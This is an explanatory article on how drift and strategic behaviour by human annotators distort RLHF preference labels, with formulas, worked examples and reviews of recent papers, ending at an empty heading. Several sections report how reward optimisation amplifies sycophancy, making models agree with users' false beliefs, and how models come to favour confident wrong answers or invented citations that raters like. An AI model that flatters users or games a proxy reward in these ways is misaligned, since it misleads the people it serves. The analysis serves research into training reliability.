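# Annotator drift and strategic labelling in human feedback for AI training

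## How do human judgements become a training signal, and how can they go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. A person, called an annotator (or "rater" or "labeler" in many papers), reads two answers to the same question and records which is better. The developer collects many thousands of these preference labels, trains a second model to predict them, and then adjusts the original model so that its answers score well on the predictions. The method suits qualities such as tone, clarity or harmlessness, which people recognise more easily than they can define.

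RLHF treats labels as measurements of quality, but annotators tire, gain practice, hold different views and respond to how they are paid. Annotator drift is a systematic change over time in how the same annotator or workforce judges comparable outputs. Strategic labelling is reporting something other than one's considered judgement to earn more, save effort or influence the trained model. Whether either does lasting damage depends on how labels become a training signal.

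### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) described in unusual detail the procedure for a model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. This model is called the base policy, where "policy" means a model seen as a rule that gives every possible output a probability. For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources, including the base policy, the current version of the model and the original human summary, and sent them to annotators in pairs. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

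Next came the reward model, which gives each output a score. The team built it from the same fine-tuned language model by adding an output layer that produces a single number. Annotators only choose, though; they never supply the number. A rule has to connect choices to scores, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

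Here r(y) is the score of output y. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A score difference of 1 means that annotators prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. At a difference of 1, about 27 labels in 100 therefore go to the lower-scoring output, so the model already allows for some inconsistency. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

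Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that pairwise labels can only reveal differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no predicted preference. So if an annotator becomes equally harsher on everything, pairwise labels won't show the change, but star ratings would.

In the last step the developer adjusts the model towards high scores. Pushing on the score alone tends to produce odd outputs, unlike any that the annotators compared, on which the reward model is unreliable. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the base policy:

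maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The symbol r̂ stands for the proxy reward, the score that training maximises in place of true quality, U. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy, and τ is the weight of the penalty. The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give: the best policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by e^(r̂/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Writing β for 1/τ gives a measure of optimisation pressure, since a larger β lets the score pull the model further from where it began. (Stiennon and colleagues use the letter β for the penalty weight itself, the inverse of its meaning here.)

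The exponential can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in what the model writes. In their main runs, Stiennon and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.05, so β was 20. If two summaries' scores differ by 0.1, then by the Bradley-Terry formula annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. At the exact optimum, training would multiply the odds of the model writing that summary rather than the other by e², or about seven. Real training algorithms only approximate that optimum. When the labels are good, the developer wants this amplification. The team's model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, produced summaries that annotators preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

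Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons in one stage. Liu and colleagues show that DPO follows from the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it requires the same of the people who supply the labels.

### What the formula requires of people, and five ways they depart from it

Those requirements are strict. All annotators must judge on the same scale, and that scale must not change during data collection. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe this as the assumption of a stable target, around which individual labels scatter. Annotators must also report what they think, and errors in different labels must be independent of one another.

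The error of the proxy reward has two parts, b and e, so that r̂ = U + b + e. The estimation error e comes from finite and noisy data and shrinks as independent labels accumulate. The misspecification b is systematic, and more labels of the same kind do not remove it. If people behaved as the formula requires and their scale matched true quality, their labels would contribute only to e. Actual labels depart from these conditions in at least five ways.

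Random slips, such as clicking on the right-hand answer when meaning to click on the left, are the mildest case. Collecting more labels reduces the random error. If the true preference for an output is 73%, the observed share has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points with 100 independent labels and less than half a point with 10,000. More labels don't remove the bias from slips at a steady rate, which pull every preference towards 50%. If one label in ten flips, an 88% preference looks like 80%. The order of the outputs stays the same, however, and training depends mostly on that order.

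Collecting more labels does not resolve stable disagreement between annotators. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer brief answers, by a score difference of 2, while the other 40% prefer detailed answers just as strongly. The pooled labels favour the brief answer 58% of the time, and more labels only make the estimate of that percentage more precise. The reward model learns a score difference of about 0.3 in favour of brief answers, a mild preference that none of the annotators hold.

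Whether disagreement between annotators counts as error depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case disagreement is noise. They may provide evidence about facts, including what a community finds offensive, in which case the split in their labels may be what the developer needs to estimate. Or they may have some authority to decide as representatives of the public, in which case a developer who averages away their disagreement has made a political choice. Coyne's criticism that published pipelines mix these roles without saying so seems fair.

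A bias that most annotators share is harder to detect than a disagreement between them. The best-known example is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review earlier studies that found people tend to prefer such answers in existing preference data, and that traced part of the sycophancy of trained models to this tendency. Suppose an accurate answer should score 1 point higher than a flattering one, but the annotators' liking for flattery adds 1.5 points to the flattering answer. The accurate answer then wins 38% of comparisons instead of 73%. A million more labels from similar annotators would give the same 38%, and checking the annotators against each other would not reveal the bias.

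When annotators drift, a label depends partly on when it was made. An annotator who rewards completeness in the first week may reward brevity after a month of reading long answers. Stiennon and colleagues worried about this "labeler drift" because existing annotators gain practice and new ones join. In most batches they included comparisons between base-policy summaries and human-written ones, and tracked how often annotators preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant, which is reassuring about that project, though changes that offset one another could also leave the overall rate constant.

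Individual changes of this sort average out if they are unrelated across annotators and have no common direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that both conditions may fail when a workforce labels under sustained stress, but this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have not yet measured the effect. Averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even when annotators err independently. Correlation between annotators separately reduces the amount of information in the data. If the errors in n labels have an average correlation of ρ, the labels carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 1,000 labels with a correlation of 0.01 carry about as much as 91 independent ones.

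In strategic labelling, annotators give labels that do not reflect their own judgement, even though that judgement may be sound. For example, an annotator whose bonus depends on matching colleagues might choose the answer they expect colleagues to choose, even if they think the other is better. Such incentives usually apply to a whole workforce, so the resulting errors can all be biased in the same direction.

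Real labels are hard to sort into these five kinds, and it is often tempting to choose the benign explanation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that the inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic, with a consistent direction, though a developer would readily attribute it to slips.

### Who does the labelling, and under what rules

Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. They paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. Recruits went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

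The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and gave more weight to those near the top. They gave no formula for trading one quality against another; annotators were to learn this "through practice and feedback". This is a sensible way to teach a skill, but it left part of the standard to the annotators' own judgement, which could change over time. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so that the team could compare annotators. The researchers also answered annotators' questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

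Despite this care, agreement was moderate. Annotators in the training data agreed with each other 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On one subset, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves only 73% of the time. Taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each annotator erred independently, and at the same rate on every pair, the majority should have reached about 81%. Shared errors, a mix of easy and hard pairs, or the researchers' own inconsistency could explain the shortfall. The team still collected only one label for most pairs, to cover as many pairs as possible.

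Other developers make these choices differently, and few publish as much. Some rely on gold questions, which are items with a known answer inserted to check an annotator's work. Coyne points out that such a check makes sense when annotators stand in for the designers, but much less when they represent the public. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methodology sections contained no statistics on agreement between annotators.

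Recent company documents confirm that the work continues but give few details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, says the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic sets worker wellness standards in its procurement contracts and expects the platforms to pay fairly. The section on these workers gives no pay rates, headcount or labelling instructions, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 2020 project's checks have a counterpart today.

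### Where human labels still enter training in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only training signal. For mathematics and much programming, a developer can reward a model whenever its answer passes an automatic check, without an annotator judging it. Liu and colleagues treat these verifiable rewards as one extension of RLHF and feedback from AI judges as another. An AI judge is a model that compares or grades outputs in place of a person, often using written principles or a rubric (a list of criteria for the task).

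*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback for training language models after their initial phase, on tasks where no automatic check exists. Researchers have also used rubrics to generate artificial preference data, and preference data to train models that write rubrics. A fault in human preference labels could therefore affect a system trained with rubrics, even if no annotator compares responses for that system.

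The companies' own disclosures show human input at several points. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and synthetic data from other models. It does not separate human from machine judgements in the preference data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its vendors create training data, in part with "experienced professionals" who represent real office work, and that OpenAI's earlier models generate more. It does not mention preference labels under any name. Meta's transparency page lists human ratings among the labels that its training data may carry. According to the newsletter article *Life After Llama*, Meta also enlisted more than 1,000 physicians to help curate health data for its Muse Spark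 model, though this work did not necessarily involve comparing answers.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their summaries under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to describe their training content. Enforcement of that duty began on 2 August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment by an Irish research group, located 80 such summaries and found problems of vagueness and incompleteness. For the largest models, then, public records show that people still supply preference labels in at least some cases, but not how many they supply or how much weight those labels carry relative to the automatic checks and the AI judges.

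## When does a shift in the labels change the trained model?

A shift in the labels changes what a model writes only if it changes the relative scores of answers to the same question. It lowers the quality of the model's answers only if it favours worse ones strongly enough to outweigh the accurate part of the reward. A short calculation makes both conditions exact, starting from the proxy reward r̂ = U + b + e, where U is true quality, b is misspecification and e is estimation error.

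### How fast training moves a feature of the answers

Take any feature f of an answer that someone could write down as a number, such as its length, or 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Since the optimal policy reweights the base policy by e^(βr̂), the average of f under it is

E_β[f] = E_base[f · e^(βr̂)] / E_base[e^(βr̂)]

To find how this average responds to more optimisation pressure, differentiate with respect to β. Each derivative of e^(βr̂) brings down a factor of r̂, and the quotient rule gives

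d/dβ E_β[f] = E_β[f · r̂] − E_β[f] · E_β[r̂] = Cov_β(f, r̂)

A feature that tends to accompany high reward becomes more common, at a speed equal to its covariance with the reward. The covariance is taken over the answers that the current policy would give to one question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this identity as a lemma in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

A shift that raises or lowers the scores of all the answers to a question equally does not affect the covariance. If an annotator grows harsher about medical questions than about cookery questions, but lowers the score of every medical answer by the same amount, the trained model will be the same as before.

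Now let the feature be the misspecification b, and then true quality U. Substituting r̂ = U + b + e gives

d/dβ E_β[b] = Var(b) + Cov(b, U) + Cov(b, e)

d/dβ E_β[U] = Var(U) + Cov(U, b) + Cov(U, e)

The systematic gap, E_β[b], is the average amount by which misspecification inflates the scores of the model's answers. The first term in each rate is a variance, which is never negative, so training against r̂ tends to increase whatever r̂ contains, whether quality or error.

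If we ignore e for now, the two rates add up to Var(U + b), which cannot be negative, so if true quality is falling, the systematic gap must be widening at least as fast. The gap can also widen while quality improves, if the reward rises faster than quality. Quality falls only if Cov(U, b) is below −Var(U), which requires b to be negatively correlated with true quality and to vary more from answer to answer than true quality does. A weaker bias against quality slows the improvement but does not reverse it.

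Estimation error, e, also harms the trained model. A developer trains on one dataset, and training rewards the chance errors in that dataset along with real quality, even though e would favour good and bad answers about equally across many hypothetical datasets. Training therefore raises the average of e, at a rate that includes Var(e). Strong optimisation makes this worse by moving the policy towards answers that annotators rarely compared, where e is large. More labels on those answers reduce the problem.

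In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) also treats RLHF as an exponential reweighting. Gans similarly concludes that RLHF helps when the learned reward matches a stable objective but can amplify the error when the reward diverges from true quality. Gans adds that a model tuned to one fixed weighting of goals loses flexibility if the goals later change.

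### A worked example

Suppose a model's answers to factual questions are either correct or wrong, and either confident or hesitant. Half are correct, but the model tends to be confident when wrong and hesitant when right. True quality U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over some months the annotators come to like a confident tone, which adds a bonus d to the score of every confident answer. With plenty of labels, e is close to zero.

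| Answer | Base probability | U | r̂ at d = 1 | r̂ at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, hesitant | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of U is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Correctness and confidence occur together in 10% of answers, compared with 25% if they were independent, so their covariance is −0.15. At β = 0, true quality therefore changes at a rate of 0.25 − 0.15d, and the systematic gap changes at a rate of 0.25d² − 0.15d.

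| Bonus d | Rate of change of true quality | Rate of change of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.175 | −0.0125 |
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.70 |

A rate of 0.10 means that raising β from 0 to 0.1 adds about one percentage point to the share of correct answers. At d = 1, annotators split evenly between a correct but hesitant answer and a wrong but confident one. This is a serious fault in the labels, and the gap widens as training begins, but accuracy still improves. Accuracy starts to fall only when d passes 1.67. At d = 2, annotators choose the wrong, confident answer over the correct, hesitant one 73% of the time, and weak optimisation makes the model less accurate. At d = 0.5, the gap narrows at first because rewarding accuracy removes confident answers, most of which are wrong, faster than the small bonus for confidence brings them back.

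These starting rates change as the policy changes. At d = 2, the share of correct answers falls from 50% to about 48% near β = 0.5, returns to 50% at β = 0.96 and reaches 84% at β = 3. It recovers because the base model sometimes gives answers that are both correct and confident, and these score highest. If the base model never produced such answers, stronger optimisation would push accuracy towards zero.

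### Severity drift cancels in comparisons, criterion drift does not

Severity drift is a change in how harsh or lenient all of an annotator's scores are. Criterion drift is a change in which features the annotator rewards, and by how much, like the growing taste for confidence in the example. A simple model of the score that an annotator would give answer y at time t contains both:

s_t(y) = U(y) + c_t + d_t · C(y)

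Here c_t is the annotator's leniency at that time, C(y) is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hesitant one, and d_t is the current bonus for confidence. When the annotator compares two answers side by side, only the difference between their scores matters:

s_t(y) − s_t(y′) = U(y) − U(y′) + d_t · [C(y) − C(y′)]

The leniency term has gone, however large it was. The bonus remains whenever one answer is confident and the other is not.

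Pooled ratings lack this protection. If an annotator rates y in March and y′ in June, the difference between the two ratings also contains c_March − c_June. Suppose annotators become half a point harsher between those months, and the developer collects ratings of an old model's answers in March and a new model's in June. The new answers will look half a point worse than they are. If they tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to penalise length. Assigning answers to months at random would turn the drift into noise, which averages out.

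Converting separately collected ratings into preference pairs brings the problem back, because the two answers in each pair were not compared in a single judgement. The cancellation also requires harshness to lower every answer's score by the same amount. An annotator who becomes harsher by finding every answer equally poor will choose between them more randomly, which moves all preferences towards 50%.

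Criterion drift remains in both kinds of data, and pooling old and new labels reduces its effect without removing it. Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers in which only one is confident, and their bonus for confidence, d, is 0 for the first half of the labels and 2 for the second half. The confident answer wins 50% of the time in the early labels and 88% in the later ones, or 69% overall. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled labels gives a bonus of about 0.80, which is below the average of 1 because win rates flatten out as they approach 100%.

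In the worked example, with a bonus of 0.80, accuracy initially improves at a rate of 0.13, but it would initially decline if the model were trained only on the later labels. Keeping old labels can therefore protect a developer from recent drift. If the early labels were faulty and the annotators had since improved, keeping the old labels would instead make the model less accurate.

Pooling also makes the fitted bonus depend on which pairs the developer collected. The same mixture of labels implies a bonus of exactly 1 on pairs that set a correct, hesitant answer against a wrong, confident one, but about 0.67 on pairs that set a correct, confident answer against a wrong, hesitant one. No single set of scores reproduces all these win rates, so the fitted bonus is a compromise. Collecting more labels in the same way would estimate that compromise more precisely but would not remove it. Persistent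 drift therefore belongs in b, even though each annotator reported an honest judgement at the time.

### How a small shift grows, and how correlation hides it

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a numerical example of a much smaller shift, which a developer might dismiss. Annotators would normally split evenly between two answers, but a fifth of the labels come from annotators working under strain, whose probability of choosing one of the answers is 0.15 higher. The pooled preference for that answer moves by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the favoured answer 0.12 higher than the other.

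With the penalty weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, training to the exact optimum turns a shift of three percentage points in the labels into an elevenfold increase in the odds of the favoured answer over the other, since e^(0.12/0.05) is about 11. The same shift has a larger effect on the reward where annotators already agree. Moving a preference from 90% to 93% changes the score difference by 0.39, rather than 0.12.

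Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and the elevenfold figure applies to only one pair. Whether a whole style of answer becomes more common depends on the covariance across everything the model might write.

Their example also shows the difference between correlated errors and an average shift in the labels, two problems that are easy to confuse. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. The design effect, the correction for correlated errors introduced earlier, is then 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, they provide only as much as about 25. The average shift is 0.03 in both cases, as it would be with no correlation.

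Correlation between annotators makes the bias harder to detect but does not create it. For a preference near 50%, 1,000 independent judgements have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while 48 have a standard error of 7.2. A three-point shift is barely detectable with 1,000 judgements and undetectable with 48. Hiring more people into the same groups hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.1 even an enormous group provides no more information than ten independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

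### From favouring agreement to a more agreeable model

Shapira and colleagues work out the same chain in detail for sycophancy. They define a feature g that is 1 when an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 when it corrects the belief. Their main theorem gives the total change produced by training at any strength, where the derivative above gives only the rate:

E_β[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(βr̂)) / Z

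Here Z is the base policy's average of e^(βr̂). Since g is either 0 or 1, the change also equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where p is the base policy's rate of agreement and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr̂) among agreeing and correcting answers. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user, so training at moderate pressure changes its rate of agreement little. Questions on which the base model sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes corrects them are the most exposed.

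*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for true quality, with U in place of g. A developer with a trusted measure of quality could therefore forecast the effect of a suspect reward model before training, by sampling answers from the base policy and scoring them with both the reward model and the trusted measure. The main difficulty is obtaining the trusted measure. In the paper's tests, a similar forecast of the gain in reward typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per question. The experiments also showed that two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, achieved much less reward than the exact optimum at the same distance from the base model, so formulas for the optimum may be a poor guide to how far a real training run will move.

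**Choosing the best of several answers.** Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without further training, by having the base model write N answers and returning the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues prove that

E_N[g] − E_base[g] = N · Cov_base(g, q^(N−1))

where q is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. A larger N gives more weight to the very top of the ranking.

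Best-of-N depends only on how answers rank, so it can respond to drift more abruptly than training with a penalty. In the worked example, with a confidence bonus of 0.9, correct, hesitant answers rank just above wrong, confident ones, and the higher-scoring of two samples is correct 75% of the time. A bonus of 1.1 reverses that ranking and accuracy drops to 43%, although weak training with the same bonus would still improve accuracy. Real scores vary continuously, so the change would be less sudden, but a small drift could still matter wherever many answers have nearly equal scores.

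Under weak optimisation, sycophancy on a question rises if answers that agree with the user's false belief receive a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues connect this condition to annotators' choices using pairs that contain one answer of each kind. For each pair, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all such pairs that the base policy would generate. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices exactly, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two kinds of answer.

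Simple win rates can be misleading about how the labels will change the model. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of comparisons on nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% on the tenth. It wins 54% overall, so annotators seem to favour agreement. But the average log-odds are −0.09, and weak optimisation would reduce agreement, because the strong preference against it on the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences for it on the other nine.

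Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result for when no single set of scores fits the labels, as happens when we pool labels from before and after a drift. The difference in mean reward is at least the mixed-pair statistic minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error in predicting preferences on these pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the subtracted term is about 0.11, which a shift of 0.12, the size in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, would barely exceed. Smaller biases may still affect the reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

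Strong optimisation can reverse an initial rise in accuracy. Weak optimisation responds to average rewards, but as β increases, the highest rewards matter more because e^(βr̂) grows so quickly. In the worked example at d = 1, accuracy initially rises. If one answer in a thousand is wrong but supports its claim with an impressive invented citation, and annotators' liking for such citations gives it a reward of 4, the starting rate hardly changes, at just under +0.10. The share of correct answers climbs to 62% near β = 1.5, then falls to 22% at β = 3 and below 4% at β = 4, as answers with invented citations come to dominate.

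The same mechanism can also improve the model, as the recovery at d = 2 showed. A developer who tests a drifted reward under light training therefore cannot assume that heavier training will move the model in the same direction. Annotators are also least likely to have compared the rare answers that decide the outcome.

**How often agreeing answers score higher.** Shapira and colleagues tested whether the condition arises in practice by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. Some prompts tentatively suggested a wrong answer; others challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to endorse the mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the rate was slightly higher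 when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They then tested whether this tilt predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt, measured on a different model's answers, and applied best-of-N to an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

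The split by direction is the paper's most persuasive result, because the theory predicted opposite movements and both appeared. The 30–40% figure needs more caution. It describes answers written to instruction, which may differ from those the base model would give without it, and it means the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The experiment also starts from reward models that were already trained, so it cannot show that annotators' preferences caused the tilt, although separate evidence suggests that annotators do favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may share the mistake.

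### Does the gap always grow?

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, claims something much stronger. The first version of this working paper defines an "alignment gap", the average excess of the proxy over true quality, and derives its growth from the covariance identity. The resulting lower bound has the form

gap at β ≥ gap at 0 + β · ρ* · Var(r̂) − c · σ/√m − c · β²

where m is the number of labels, σ is their noise, c is a constant, and ρ* measures how closely misspecification follows the proxy reward. Gaikwad concludes that the gap "always wins", and lists annotator drift and sycophancy among the failures that follow.

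The identity is sound, but the conclusion depends on assuming that ρ* is positive. In the worked example with d = 0.5, the covariance between misspecification and reward is initially negative, and the gap narrows. The bound applies only to the gap, so quality may be improving even while the gap grows.

One corollary in the first version also wrongly treats annotator drift as part of the noise σ. The noise term σ/√m vanishes as labels accumulate, so this would mean a developer could remove the effect of drift by buying more labels. That is true only when annotators drift individually, with no common direction. A remark elsewhere in the same version attributes drift to the covariance structure, which is the better account. Gaikwad treats strategic labels more consistently, by adding to the covariance an amount proportional to their share of the labels. The paper assumes that this amount is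 always positive, but annotators could also misreport in ways that cancel out or happen to favour better answers.

According to another theorem in the first version, the gap grows without limit as β increases. That cannot happen if proxy and quality are both bounded, as the paper assumes. As the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, the rewards of its answers vary less and the covariance shrinks towards zero. In the worked example, the systematic gap cannot exceed d.

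Gaikwad's experiments add little on drift. Gaikwad reports that the gap rose with optimisation pressure under five training methods, on a total budget below $250. Gaikwad tested annotator drift without annotators, by retraining reward models on data with a shifted style, after which the gap oscillated.

A later version replaces the general law with a narrower claim about how many labels a developer needs. It assumes that feedback is biased on a fraction α of questions and that the learner must work out which of two possible reward functions is true. With n labels, the expected loss is at least (γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where γ is the value at stake and κ grows with the strength of the bias. Gaikwad also shows that an "oracle" flagging the affected questions would let a developer resolve the uncertainty with a number of queries proportional to 1/(αε²), where ε is the strength of the bias. This version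 keeps statements about growing gaps but adds an explicit condition on the covariance. It replaces the earlier measurements with a protocol for synthetic experiments.

The new claim is more careful, but its setup has a problem. On the flagged questions, annotators lean towards the better answer in one of the two possible worlds and equally strongly away from it in the other. If there are only two answers and the better one differs between the worlds, as in the paper's synthetic protocol, annotators make the same choices in both worlds. No number of labels could then distinguish the worlds, and flagging the questions would not help unless someone also knew the direction of the bias. The bound shrinks to zero as labels accumulate, so it understates the difficulty in this case, which is the one that resembles persistent drift.

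### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Some drift changes a model's style without affecting its quality. Suppose the base model in the worked example were equally likely to be correct whether it sounded confident or hesitant. A bonus for confidence, whatever its size, would then make the model more confident and widen the gap, but the share of correct answers at each β would be the same as without drift. If confident answers were more often correct, the bonus would speed up the improvement in accuracy. The same drift could therefore harm one model and help another, depending on how the base model behaves.

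The covariance argument describes the optimum that training is meant to reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies the path taken by policy gradient methods, which adjust a model in small steps towards higher reward. In the paper's simplest setting, each answer attracts probability in proportion to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the current average.

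Two kinds of error are mostly harmless. The first is a mistaken score that falls below the model's average reward at the start of training. An answer with such a score generally won't gain probability, so it matters little whether the score is slightly or far too low. The exception is an excellent answer scored too low, which the model may fail to learn. The second is an error on a very unlikely answer, which has a negligible effect because the model gives that answer little weight at each step.

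This last result is consistent with the example of the invented citations, in which one answer in a thousand eventually took over. Shang and colleagues fix the length of training and ask how rare an answer must be for an error on it to stay harmless. The maximum probability their bound allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error on a rare answer that does no harm in a short run may become decisive if training continues.

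Some labelling errors can even speed up training. Shang and colleagues consider a best answer with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and several bad ones worth −1. If the model starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, accurate rewards make it concentrate on the mediocre answer. Progress then stalls, and the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the mediocre answer wrongly receives −1, the model moves directly towards the best answer. By the same reasoning, annotators who grew impatient with passable answers might speed up training, while annotators who grew generous towards common but poor answers could slow it down.

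These proofs cover a simplified model answering one question, with exact gradients and no penalty for moving away from the base policy. Some practical experiments are consistent with them. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full compliance could teach it both.

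They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and checked whether a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs predicted how much it improved the language model. Accuracy scores that ignored the probably harmless errors usually predicted this better than ordinary scores did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. So a developer who finds that drift has altered 5% of the labels knows very little about the damage without checking which answers the altered labels favour and how often the model gives them.

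## Where do annotators disagree, and which biases do they share?

Annotators who compare the same pairs of answers typically agree on 70–80% of them. Comparing their labels cannot reveal a bias that most annotators share, so a developer has to look for it in other ways, such as changing one feature of the answers or asking experts to check the facts.

### How often annotators agree

An agreement rate means little until we know how often annotators would agree by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

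κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each annotator gave the same mix of answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For a choice between two answers shown in random order, p_e is about 50%, so the 72% agreement in the 2020 summarisation project corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44.

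*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 independently label each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and kappa was 0.428. By topic, kappa ranged from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts agreed about 75% of the time on law and regulation and 67% on the arts, so they often disagreed even about law.

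The same paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, but the true limit could be higher. Suppose that in every pair, 83% of experts prefer the same answer. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time.

Detailed criteria may raise agreement. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 preference pairs on legal questions, reports around 80% agreement between annotators who followed a rubric and could not see each other's labels. This check covered 5% of the pairs, or about 67, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points.

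Disagreement looks more common when more people judge each pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the public datasets MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

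Random mistakes could produce figures of this size. Four annotators who each pick the better answer 90% of the time, independently, would split on 34% of pairs. But mistakes are a less plausible explanation for the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite answers.

Raw agreement can also be high when annotators have shown almost no ability to tell cases apart. On one judgement in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. Each annotator gave a single answer for nearly every item, so chance would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.010. When the same annotators had to select every acceptable reply to a request, their selections matched exactly in only 62% of cases.

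### Why annotators disagree

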